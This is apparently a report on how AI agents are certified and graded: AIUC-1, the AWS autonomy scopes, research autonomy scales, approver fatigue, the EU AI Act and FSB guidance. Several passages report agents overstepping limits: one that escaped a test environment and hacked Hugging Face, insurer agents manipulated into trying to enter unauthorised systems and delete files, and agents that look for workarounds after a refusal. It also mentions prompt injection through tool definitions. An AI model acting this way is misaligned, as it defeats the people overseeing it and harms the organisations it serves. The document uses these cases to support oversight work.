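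Certificates can also differ because some items are optional. In AIUC's submission, human approval of sensitive tool calls is a supplemental control that a company can select, and the requirement to let users pause or stop the system is also optional. A refund agent that pays out without human approval can therefore qualify, provided its other controls are adequate. A buyer who cares about human approval may need to see the scoping document, since the certificate alone may not show whether the agent has that control.

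### Changes from release to release

AIUC reviews the standard every quarter, and the requirements have followed what companies build.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | AIUC launches publicly and presents AIUC-1 |
| January 2026 | Voice controls and the scoping questionnaire arrive |
| Second quarter of 2026 | The update concentrates on tool connections, agent permissions and third-party risk |
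| July 15, 2026 | The text includes the requirements on secrets and generated code |

LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a catalogue entry for the January version, lists 49 controls, which matches the July list without the two newer requirements. In the first quarter, AIUC also merged the requirement on recording change approvals into the one on accountability, and the requirement on transparency reports into a broader one on documentation.

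The *AIUC-1* wiki entry gives the theme of the second-quarter update as "Strengthening MCP security, agent permissions & third-party risk". MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way to connect models to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. Under the July text, a company should restrict its agent to approved MCP servers and verify the identity of anyone who connects to its own servers. It may also monitor approved tools for unauthorised changes to their definitions. A tool's definition describes the tool to the model, so someone who can edit it can plant an instruction there.

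The next release is due in October 2026, on a quarterly schedule. A coding agent's certificate from February could be valid but predate the requirement on generated code. AIUC recommends that assurance records state which version of the criteria the assessor used, and buyers of AIUC-1-certified agents should look for this detail.

### Matching the certificate to the agent

A certificate that names one deployment helps buyers only if they check that it covers the agent they will use. Fieldguide, which sells AI software to audit firms, warns that a supplier can hold a certificate for a general-purpose chatbot while the agent that does the client's work remains untested. It advises firms to look for adversarial testing of the specific configuration in production, with scenarios drawn from audit work. For an accountant, testing whether an audit agent can be made to accept a forged invoice is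 more useful than testing whether it can be made to swear at a user.

Displaying the certificate on a company's listing can obscure the fact that the assessment covered particular agents, not the whole company. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*, reports that companies in the Alliance's registry can now add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their listing if they hold the certificate. A buyer who sees the mark knows that at least one of the company's agents has passed, and should ask which.

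The joint offering with the AICPA, announced in October 2026, creates a similar problem because it has two boundaries. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as combined assurance for AI agents. The combination covers model behaviour that SOC 2 leaves out. However, management's system description for SOC 2 may cover a whole platform while the AIUC-1 scope names one agent on it, so the buyer needs to find the agent in both documents.

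Even a perfect match covers only the configuration the supplier presented. If a shop buys the refund agent and raises its refund ceiling, it needs to be clear whether the supplier or the shop was responsible for that setting. AIUC-1 has an optional control for this, a document that divides security duties between the platform and the company deploying the agent. When many customers will configure an agent themselves, a buyer should probably ask for this document before any other optional item.

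## Grading systems by how far they act alone

An AIUC-1 assessment takes weeks, so a company with forty agents needs a way to decide how closely to examine each one. Several frameworks grade agents by autonomy, with more scrutiny for those that work with less human involvement.

Suppose the refund agent gets three refunds wrong in a day. If it only recommends refunds and a clerk issues them, the clerk may catch two. If it pays customers itself, all three go out, and the shop learns of them when someone checks the accounts. If it also decides when to run, it could repeat the mistake all weekend without anyone knowing it is running. The fewer chances a person has to notice a mistake, the more the shop depends on limiting and monitoring the agent.

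*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that rules without such gradations would hold very different agents to the same standards, creating needless barriers for some and dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) adds that the type of safeguard needed also changes with autonomy. At the lower two of its five levels, human oversight, input filters and a restricted set of actions can handle most risks. At higher levels, safety has to come increasingly from the design of the whole system.

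### The four AWS scopes

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, grades systems into four scopes by their autonomy and agency in *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a post on its security blog. Agency is what a system is permitted to do, including which other systems it can reach and what it can change there, so it is similar to access. AWS explains the scopes with the example of an agent that schedules meetings.

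In Scope 1, "no agency", an agent asked to find a time for a meeting follows a fixed path, searches the calendars and suggests some slots, but the user has to make the booking. In Scope 2, "prescribed agency", the agent can also send the invitation once the user has approved it. It can read and analyse data without asking, but it needs approval for every significant change.

In Scope 3, "supervised agency", the user asks for a meeting and the agent books the best slot without checking back. The agent plans the steps and chooses the tools itself, and it can ask for guidance but doesn't need it to continue. In Scope 4, "full agency", the agent books a meeting without being asked, after reading in the summary of a video call that six people agreed to meet on Friday.

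Three questions are enough to separate the scopes.

| Scope | Can the agent change anything? | Must a person approve each change? | Must a person start the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: No agency | No | Nothing to approve | Yes |
| 2: Prescribed agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3: Supervised agency | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4: Full agency | Yes | No | No |

A small change in configuration can therefore move a system to a higher scope. The scheduling agent goes from Scope 1 to Scope 2 when it gains permission to write to calendars, from Scope 2 to Scope 3 when the company removes the approval step, and from Scope 3 to Scope 4 when events can trigger it.

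AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* page suggests controls for each scope in six areas of security: identity, memory and data, logging, controls on the agent and its model, limits on its actions, and the coordination of its tools. The controls become stricter with each scope. For logging, companies should record the system's activity in Scope 1, also record who approved what in Scope 2, capture the agent's reasoning as well as its actions in Scope 3, and analyse its behaviour continuously in Scope 4. AWS advises companies to start in Scope 1 or 2 and move up as their confidence and security improve. It doesn't expect the higher scopes to reduce people's work overall, because staff who no longer approve actions have to do more auditing and manage more complex controls.

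The matrix is a security guide from AWS, which calls it a "mental model". Companies use it to classify their own systems, and AWS neither appoints an assessor to check the result nor issues a certificate. An assessor could still use the three questions, since the answers are mostly visible in an agent's settings.

One weakness of the matrix is that agency and autonomy rise together, from none to limited, high and full. AWS notes that an agent's levels of agency and autonomy can differ, but no scope describes such an agent. A refund agent with broad access belongs in Scope 2 if a manager approves every payment, even though AWS describes agency in that scope as limited. The overnight file-tidying agent could be placed in Scope 4, alongside systems with comprehensive access, if it starts itself. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposes a version with more dimensions.

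### Levels in public guidance and in a draft certificate

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley published a risk-management profile for agentic AI in February 2026. The profile defines six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person is in direct control, to L5, where users only observe. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, systems at L4 and L5 need extra oversight, including emergency shutdown, comprehensive logs and role-based permissions. Buyers should ask suppliers to disclose an agent's level.

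Some of the profile's safeguards apply at any level. For example, a person should approve any external communication, so the refund agent's emails would need approval even if the agent had a low grade. The profile is voluntary guidance that builds on NIST's risk framework. It acknowledges that classifications of agents vary widely and that people apply them inconsistently.

The Cloud Security Alliance drafted a scheme for certifying agents in March 2026, as an extension of STAR. It still appears to be a proposal, since the Alliance's STAR for AI page lists no separate tier for agents. In April the Alliance announced a STAR annex on catastrophic risk, in *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026). In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) presented the AIUC-1 trustmark in its registry as extending its assurance work into agentic AI. For now, the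 Alliance points buyers to another organisation's certificate for agents, and a supplier that advertises an agentic STAR certificate would need to explain the claim.

The Australian Government's addendum to its AI technical standard goes further by linking autonomy to whether a project can proceed. Agencies must not take an agentic system past early design or experiments until they have confirmed the quality, governance and security of its data and assessed the data as fit for "the level of autonomy". Suppose 2% of the addresses in a benefits database are out of date. A clerk who looks up one address at a time may notice a wrong one and correct it, but an agent that sends 10,000 letters overnight will send about 200 to the wrong place.

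The addendum also calls for safeguards in proportion to an agency's use of agents. It is addressed to government agencies, so private companies have no duty under it, although a company's contract to sell agents to an agency may include the same requirements. The Australian Government describes the material as best-practice guidance, but words many of the criteria as things agencies "must" do. The data rule doesn't include a scale of autonomy, so each agency has to decide how autonomous its system is and what data suits that level.

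### A threshold for entry

Most of these frameworks grade every agent. A certification scheme can also use autonomy to decide whether to assess a system at all. Agent Certified, a small private scheme, has an explicit test in Future Proof Intelligence's *European AI Agent Certification Standard* (2026). A system is eligible if it meets four conditions:

- It uses a large language model or similar generative model as its main reasoning component.
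- It has access to at least one outside tool, data source or environment for running code.
- Its actions or outputs have real consequences for an organisation or business.
- It has at least partial autonomy, meaning that some of its actions don't need explicit human approval.

The scheme excludes plain chat interfaces and systems that have no tools and take no actions. It also excludes systems whose deployer cannot meaningfully configure the safety controls.

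The autonomy condition is hard to apply when an agent needs approval for only some of what it does. Suppose a manager approves every payment the refund agent makes, but the agent searches the order database without approval. The agent is eligible if a search counts as an action, but not if only changes count. If only changes count, a company could take an agent out of scope by adding an approval button, even if nobody reads the requests.

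Once a system is eligible, greater autonomy doesn't lower its score. The assessor scores seven areas of control, including how clearly the company has set and enforced limits on what the agent may do alone. In the scheme's worked examples, a fully autonomous trading agent with strong controls gets 93 out of 100, and a financial recommendation agent with weaker controls gets 50.

The standard is a private firm's methodology, not a European standards body's, despite the word "European" in its title. Version 2.0 appeared a week after version 1.0. One worked example breaks the scheme's own rules by giving a customer service chatbot the "Advanced" tier with a 5 in one area, although that tier requires at least 6 in every area. The test is a useful example of a written threshold, but a buyer should not give the certificate much weight yet.

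### The same agent on different scales

Researchers have proposed many other scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the agent's work, an approver hears from it only when a risky step needs consent, and an observer can do little more than watch. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability, and suggest "autonomy certificates" to record an agent's level.

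*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar idea for use at ExxonMobil. A reviewer first rates what a system can do, from C1 to C5. The rating sets an upper limit on the autonomy the company may allow, from A1 to A5. The reviewer then looks for a level within that limit at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where a person carries out each task and only calls on the agent for help, the system needs a redesign.

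ExxonMobil rated an agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data at C4, but runs it at A3, under supervision, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Zheng and colleagues note that the company could also run it at A2, where it would only recommend repairs. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could operate at A3, but the company limits it to advice because a wrong decision about equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

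These cases show why testing the model isn't enough to determine an agent's level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A benchmark would give the data-repair agent the same score at A2 as at A3, even though it can't change the data at A2.

The scales also disagree with one another. The table applies the wording of three of them to four versions of the refund agent.

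| Version of the refund agent | AWS | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends refunds, and a clerk pays them | Scope 1 | L1 or L2 | A2 |
| Handles the request, but a manager approves every payment | Scope 2 | Arguably L4 | A3 |
| Pays up to $100 alone and asks about larger refunds | Scope 3 for small refunds, Scope 2 for large ones | L4 | A3 or A4 |
| Looks for late parcels and refunds customers unasked | Scope 4 | L5 | A4 or A5 |

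The version that needs a manager's approval for every payment is in the lower half of the AWS matrix but could be near the top of the scale by Feng and colleagues, because the agent does everything except give the final consent. The names of the levels can also mislead. Feng and colleagues name levels after the user's role and put "collaborator" below "consultant", while the 2025 survey of security risks names them after the agent's role and puts consultants below collaborators. Because the scales differ this much, a supplier that discloses only "level 3" tells a buyer very little.

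*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) deals with part of this problem by giving each of its levels, from 0 to 4, a verifiable criterion. At Level 2, for instance, the system recommends actions from a fixed catalogue and logs every recommendation, and a person decides whether to carry them out. An assessor can ask to see the catalogue and the log.

### Whether two assessors would agree

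A certificate based on levels is not very useful if the level depends on who did the grading. There is not much direct evidence on whether reviewers agree. Zheng and colleagues want different reviewers to reach consistent conclusions about similar systems, but they leave studying how reviewers' judgements vary to future work.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, by Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), combines the five autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues with twelve risk scores, each from 1 to 3. A system that scores 3 on any risk, or is fully autonomous, goes in the highest of three risk tiers. An advisory system with little autonomy can therefore rank as high risk if it handles regulated data. Liu, Saxena and Asthana concede that users may interpret the framework differently and get different results.

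The framework's examples suggest that assessors could easily grade the same agent differently. The framework places a typical transaction agent at L3 and in the medium tier, with a score of 1 for its authority to act. But its rubric reserves that score for read-only or advisory systems and gives a 3 to systems with full authority to execute transactions. A score of 3 would put the same agent in the high tier. The framework also counts customer service agents that resolve tickets independently as "autonomous agents", which it mostly places at L5. The refund agent fits both descriptions, so two careful assessors could put it in different tiers.

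Studies of related judgements have found limited agreement between annotators. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators read 156 scenarios and decided whether an agent should act, ask, request or refuse. Their agreement was 0.437 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.543 when the only choice was between acting and not acting. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators used the same rubric to mark where someone should intervene across 56 agent actions. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions respectively, and no action was flagged by all three.

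Even experts seem to disagree about how much human involvement a task needs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) recruited 52 AI experts to rate this, among other things, for various work tasks. Their agreement was only 0.511, even though extra reviews kept the ratings for each task close together.

All three studies asked for opinions about what an agent should do or how much help it needs. Assessors ought to agree more often on whether an approval step exists, because they can look it up. This is a reason to define levels by settings, as the AWS matrix does, rather than by broad terms like "supervised" or "bounded".

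Numerical scores don't remove the difficulty either. Agent Certified aims for two assessors with the same evidence to score within one point of each other in each area. But if one assessor scores a point higher in all seven areas, that assessor's total is 10 points higher out of 100. The "Certified" and "Advanced" tiers each cover 20 points, so assessors who meet the scheme's target could still award different tiers.

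### Autonomy that varies by task

Few agents have a single degree of autonomy. The refund agent may search orders freely, pay small refunds alone and ask before paying large ones. Grading it by its most autonomous action is the cautious choice. Liu and colleagues do something similar for systems with several agents, giving each system the highest tier of any agent in it. But an agent that does one trivial job alone then gets the same grade as one that does everything alone.

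Grading each kind of action separately is more informative than giving the whole agent one level. To earn full marks for its limits under Agent Certified, a company must classify every kind of action as fully autonomous, subject to human confirmation past a threshold, or permanently prohibited. For the refund agent, order searches would be autonomous, refunds over $100 would need confirmation, and changes to a customer's bank details would be prohibited. An assessor can test each of these, and two assessors are less likely to disagree. The overall level is then needed only to set how thorough the assessment should be.

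Autonomy can also change over time. AWS recommends that systems automatically reduce an agent's autonomy after a security event. Users can also increase it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that the coding tools Copilot CLI and Codex let users choose between approving one action and granting broader permission for a session or longer. An agent that asks for approval during an assessment may therefore stop asking later. Assessors should grade the agent at the most autonomous setting available to users, excluding any the company has locked.

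### The approver who accepts everything

An approval step lowers an agent's grade on most of these scales, but it protects people only if the approver pays attention. In the screening for a small user study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only 3 of 16 participants read permission prompts carefully. Thirteen used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't give users enough information to decide. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the file will do.

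The practitioners' study likewise warns that repeated approval may be a sign of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It also found that a refusal does not always stop an agent, because agents are designed to look for another way. If a manager rejects a refund, the agent might try to issue store credit.

This evidence comes mainly from people using coding tools and similar assistants, and the samples are small or consist of reported problems. It doesn't show how often a manager in a refund department would approve a bad payment, but it is reason enough for an assessor not to treat an approval button as proof of oversight.

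Better design may help, since people in the user study chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often when the interface offered more specific options. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several approaches, including approval of a whole plan and screening that interrupts people only for risky actions. Only screening is meant to keep fatigue low and security high, and no product had adopted it.

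AWS lists effective oversight among the main challenges of Scope 2 and recommends training for approvers. Most of its other suggestions for the scope, such as signed approvals and stronger logins, help show who approved an action but not whether that person read the request. The approval rate doesn't show this either, because if 99% of the agent's requests are sound, a careful manager will approve about 99% of them.

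A more direct check would be to add plainly wrong refunds to the manager's queue, with payments blocked, and count how many the manager rejects. If 18 of 20 get through, the agent is in effect paying customers without approval, and the assessor should grade it that way.

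## Selecting systems by use and consequence

Suppose a bank has two AI systems. One scores loan applications for loan officers, who nearly always follow the score. It can't change a record or send an email. The other is an agent that sorts archived files overnight without asking anyone. On the AWS matrix, the loan system belongs in Scope 1 and the file agent, if it starts itself, in Scope 4. Agent Certified would not accept the loan system, because it has no tools and takes no actions.

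If each system gets 2% of 50,000 cases wrong, the file agent puts 1,000 documents in the wrong folders. Staff look for the ones they need and move them back. The loan tool gives 1,000 reliable borrowers a score that is too low, and most of them leave without a loan. The bank may never notice, because people who don't get a loan can't show that they would have repaid it.

Selecting systems by use puts the loan tool first and helps people who have no bargaining power. A shop buying a refund agent can refuse to sign until the seller produces a certificate, but a loan applicant can hardly demand one from the bank. Uses also change more slowly than technology, so a rule about credit decisions can cover a plain scoring model today and an agent that interviews applicants next year.

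### What counts as an AI system in the EU

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, selects systems largely by use, but software must first meet the Act's definition of an AI system. The Act defines this as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy and that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

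The autonomy part of the definition is easy to meet. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets it as some independence from human involvement, which excludes systems that people operate entirely by hand. The loan tool qualifies because it calculates the score itself.

Inference is the harder part of the definition. Software that only applies a rule written by bank staff, such as rejecting anyone who earns under €20,000, is not an AI system, although it could turn away as many people as a trained model. Under the guidelines, established methods such as linear and logistic regression can also fall outside the definition. Lenders have built credit scores with logistic regression for decades, so it is debatable whether some older tools count as AI systems.

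### Two routes to high risk

The Act bans some uses outright. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, adds two more bans that apply from December 2, 2026, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The new bans cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

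Other systems are high-risk. Before putting one on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A system can become high-risk in two ways.

An AI system qualifies by the first route if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws already require an outside body to assess the product. Software that looks for signs of disease in heart scans would qualify if it is a medical device that needs outside approval.

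The second is through a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The Act names particular uses within each area, such as assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance under essential services.

The shop's refund agent does none of these things, so it is not high-risk under the Act, even in the version that pays up to $1,000 without approval. Its provider still generally has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. If the shop also had the agent judge which customers can afford to pay in instalments, the agent would probably become a high-risk credit system, even if its payment tool, login and degree of autonomy stayed the same.

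A list of uses can also leave out systems with serious consequences. The entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that looks for fraud and freezes accounts on its own, although a frozen account can hurt a customer more than a refused loan.

### Exceptions for minor tasks

A system in one of the listed areas can still avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The Act allows this for four kinds of task:

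- narrow procedural work, such as sorting incoming documents by type
- improving something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating an applicant's documents

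None of these exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. The loan tool profiles people because it uses their personal data to evaluate their finances automatically.

These exceptions depend on how much the system influences a decision rather than how autonomously it works. An unsupervised agent that indexes every loan application overnight may qualify for an exception, but a tool that ranks the same applications for an officer does not, even if the officer makes every decision. Most autonomy scales would rate the tool lower because of the officer's role.

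The exceptions also don't depend on access. The indexing agent might have a login that opens every customer's bank statements, and a planted instruction could lead it to send them to a thief. The provider could still argue that indexing is only preparatory, although other laws on data protection and security would apply.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. They must document their reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request. The authorities can overrule a wrong classification, but they might not review it until something has gone wrong.

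### Who carries out the assessment

For most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside examiner. It checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets the applicable rules.

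Providers of biometric systems can assess their own systems if they have fully applied harmonised standards, the technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet the law. Otherwise, a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated, must do the assessment.

| System | Why it is high-risk | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Loan scoring tool | Listed use | The provider |
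| Remote face recognition | Listed use | The provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body |
| Heart-scan software in a device that needs outside approval | Regulated product | The notified body that assesses the device |

The Act is right to select the loan tool for assessment, but it lets the provider assess it, so the tool can reach the market without any independent assessment. AIUC's definition of assurance would exclude the provider's check unless the people who did it were separate from those who developed the tool.

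These duties don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the AI Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. The deadline for systems with uses listed in Annex III moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The National Law Review includes credit assessment among the postponed uses and warns companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause.

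The date for AI in regulated products is August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment also clarifies the grace period for systems already on the market, which a system can lose if its design changes significantly.

### When the buyer chooses the use

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This works for a loan scoring tool, because the provider knows what the tool is for. The rule is harder to apply to an agent that can do almost any office task.

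Suppose a shop buys such an agent to answer emails and arrange meetings. A manager then gives it 80 job applications and asks for the best ten. Filtering job applications is a listed use, so an agent sold for this purpose would be high-risk. The manager's request changed how the shop's agent is used without changing its model, tools or permissions.

The Act deals with this partly by moving responsibility. If a deployer changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the deployer becomes its provider, with the provider's duties. That rule expressly covers general-purpose AI systems, and it fits a shop that adopts the agent as its regular recruitment tool. It is less clear whether a manager who makes one request has changed the system's purpose or only used it in a way the seller never intended.

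The original provider normally has to give the new provider the information and technical help it needs to comply, unless the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn the agent into a high-risk system. Sellers therefore have a good reason to exclude recruitment in their terms. If the shop used the agent for recruitment anyway, it would have to document and assess the agent with little help from the company that built it.

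An exclusion in the small print shouldn't be decisive if the seller's advertising contradicts it. Sales material helps define the intended purpose, so a company that promotes its agent for "all your hiring needs" would have difficulty arguing that it never intended the agent for recruitment. A technical exclusion would be more useful. For example, the seller could have the agent refuse to rank applicants, and an assessor could test whether it does.

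Treating every versatile agent as high-risk would avoid the uncertainty but impose a heavy burden. The legal scholars Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer considered a similar problem with generative models in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), before the Act was final. They argued that the law should focus on concrete high-risk applications instead of the pre-trained model, since a developer can't realistically assess every possible use. *Ahead of the Curve* (2025), from the think tank The Future Society, applies the Act directly to agents. It divides responsibility among the companies that provide the model, build the agent and use the agent.

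The 2024 text of the Act doesn't use the term "AI agent". Autonomy and access still affect several decisions under the Act, but not whether a use is on the list.

| Decision under the Act | Does autonomy count? | Does access count? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the software an AI system? | Yes, but very little is enough | No |
| Does its intended purpose match a use in Annex III? | No | No |
| Should the Commission change the list of uses? | Yes, along with people's ability to override the system | Partly, through the nature and amount of data the system uses |
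| Does a general-purpose model pose systemic risk? | Yes, as one criterion | Yes, including the tools the model can use |
| How much human oversight does a high-risk system need? | Yes, along with risk and context | Only through its effect on risk |

The EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate models based on criteria that include a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. These rules place duties on the model's developer, but don't require anyone to check what access a business gives an agent built on the model.

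### Materiality and risk in finance

The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, recommends that financial institutions assess both materiality, which is how important a use is, and risk, which is the harm a system could do. Institutions can assess both in one process, but the report treats them as "different concepts".

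Materiality is how important an AI use is to the institution's survival, critical operations and ability to meet its main legal duties, including those to customers. An assessor would first ask how critical the business line is, and then how much it relies on the AI. A tool that sorts documents for the lending department supports a critical business, but the department could manage without it. A scoring tool is material if the department can't make loans without it.

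Risk comes from features of the system that could harm the institution or its customers. The FSB's draft mentions autonomy, capabilities, complexity, access to systems and sensitive data, and the range of actions the AI can take. It also includes weak security, dependence on suppliers, how easily the institution could replace the system, and whether people can realistically oversee it. Here is how a bank might rate four systems:

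| System | Materiality | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that sorts a folder of old newsletters | Low | Low |
| Filing agent whose login opens every customer record | Low | High |
| Daily cash forecast that staff can check and redo by hand | High | Low |
| Scoring tool for the bank's main lending business | High | High |

A bank that considered only materiality would overlook the filing agent. The FSB gives almost the same example, in which an agent has a minor task but can access IT systems or a large amount of sensitive data, and causes significant harm when it acts outside its limits. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, describes a real case in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. The agent was being tested, so an assessor would have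 learned little about the danger from its importance to any business's daily operations.

The FSB also separates inherent risk, which exists before the institution applies safeguards, from residual risk, which remains afterwards. The filing agent has high inherent risk because of its login. If the bank restricts the login to the archive, the residual risk falls, but the agent's materiality stays the same. Banks can often reduce access this way without giving up the use, which is a practical reason to record the two ratings separately.

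Materiality and risk ratings can both go out of date. The FSB notes that institutions often try AI in less critical work first and extend it as they gain confidence. It expects them to reassess materiality at regular intervals and before steps such as moving the AI into critical operations, and to reassess risk after incidents or a decline in performance. Reassessment suits a general-purpose agent better than a single classification at the time of sale, because the institution can review the agent when it is put to a new use.

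But the bank has to know about the new job. A loan officer might start asking an office agent which applicants look unreliable without anyone having decided to extend its use. The draft recommends monitoring the tools and records agents use for signs that they are going beyond their task, such as searches of databases they don't need. Monitoring could reveal the loan officer's new use if the agent has to look up customers, but not if the officer pastes in the applications.

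A system's intended use also affects how much explanation an institution should expect from it. The draft accepts less explainable AI for some fraud detection, where better predictions may justify using it, but suggests that AI used heavily for credit or insurance decisions may need to be more explainable. This allowance for fraud detection, like the EU's exclusion, suits a tool that alerts an investigator better than one that freezes accounts itself.

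AIUC endorsed the distinction between materiality and risk but suggested changes that could blur it. It asked the FSB to list common factors for assessing materiality and criticality, including authority over transactions, access to sensitive data, reversibility and autonomy. Like AIUC's exposure indicators, most of these factors describe how a system could do harm, so they fit better under risk. If broad access alone made a system material, the filing agent could rank beside the main lending tool, and the board's list of systems the bank's business depends on would be less useful.

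AIUC's request for common factors still has some merit, because the FSB leaves the ratings to each institution. Two banks could rate the same filing agent differently, as they could under ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC didn't ask for universal numerical thresholds, which would be hard to set because a $1 million error could ruin a small lender and barely affect a large one.

### The FSB's final guidance

The FSB published its final report on October 15, 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists 12 voluntary practices, four on governance across the organisation and eight on managing AI throughout its life. In DIGIT's summary, institutions assess each application's risks and significance before deployment and during use. Larger institutions and those that use AI in critical functions may need stronger safeguards.

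The final report is firmer about agents than the draft. According to The Express Tribune, the FSB calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses. The FSB attributes the change to feedback on the draft, financial institutions' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. It also dropped the draft's suggestion that institutions adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", and instead warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

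A case study in the final report supports that caution. According to DIGIT, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files. An agent doing routine office work could do the same if it had a similar login.

The FSB now also recommends that institutions set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The draft had already suggested requiring approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value, and placing a person between the agent and the payment system. With triggers for particular actions, the filing agent could move documents freely but would need approval to delete one or open a customer record outside the archive.

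## What agents must show once they are in scope

Once an agent is in scope, the company has to give the assessor evidence that its controls exist and work. For example, the July 2026 text of AIUC-1, which AIUC attached to its submission to the FSB, has 51 active requirements in six domains: data and privacy (8), security (10), safety (12), reliability (4), accountability (15) and society (2).

Australia and Singapore have published guidance on many of the same topics. The Australian Government's addendum has eight statements about agents, with 25 criteria in total. Seven of those criteria concern how an agency designs decision points and approvals. Singapore launched a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 to help organisations deploy agents responsibly. In October it added a starter kit for testing agents, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms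 test AI agents* (Chee, 2026).

A company can earn a certificate for an agent under AIUC-1, while the Australian and Singaporean documents are guidance. A firm that follows them has its own records to show a buyer, and perhaps a tester's report. Singapore accredits testers after evaluating their technical competence, track record and finances. In October it announced the first five: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. An agent that passes one of their tests does not itself become accredited.

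### Mandatory, optional and supplemental

Each requirement in AIUC-1 is either mandatory or optional. The controls under a requirement are core if a company should have them and supplemental if it may add them. A company can therefore meet a mandatory requirement without adopting every control listed under it.

AIUC's submission treats five requirements as optional:

- flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007)
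- monitoring outputs across categories of risk (C008)
- letting users give feedback and intervene (C009)
- running a quality management system (E013)
- documenting how the system works, for example in model cards (E017)

Some security requirements are optional too. The vendor Aguardic describes an earlier version with 49 requirements. It says the security domain had both mandatory and optional requirements, and that all seven data and privacy requirements were mandatory.

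Three of the five optional requirements on AIUC's list help a company notice or stop a problem after launch. Because these are optional, a company could earn the certificate without anyone regularly sampling, between outside tests, what its agent tells customers. The company would still have to monitor the agent's tool calls, so it would probably notice a bad payment sooner than a bad answer.

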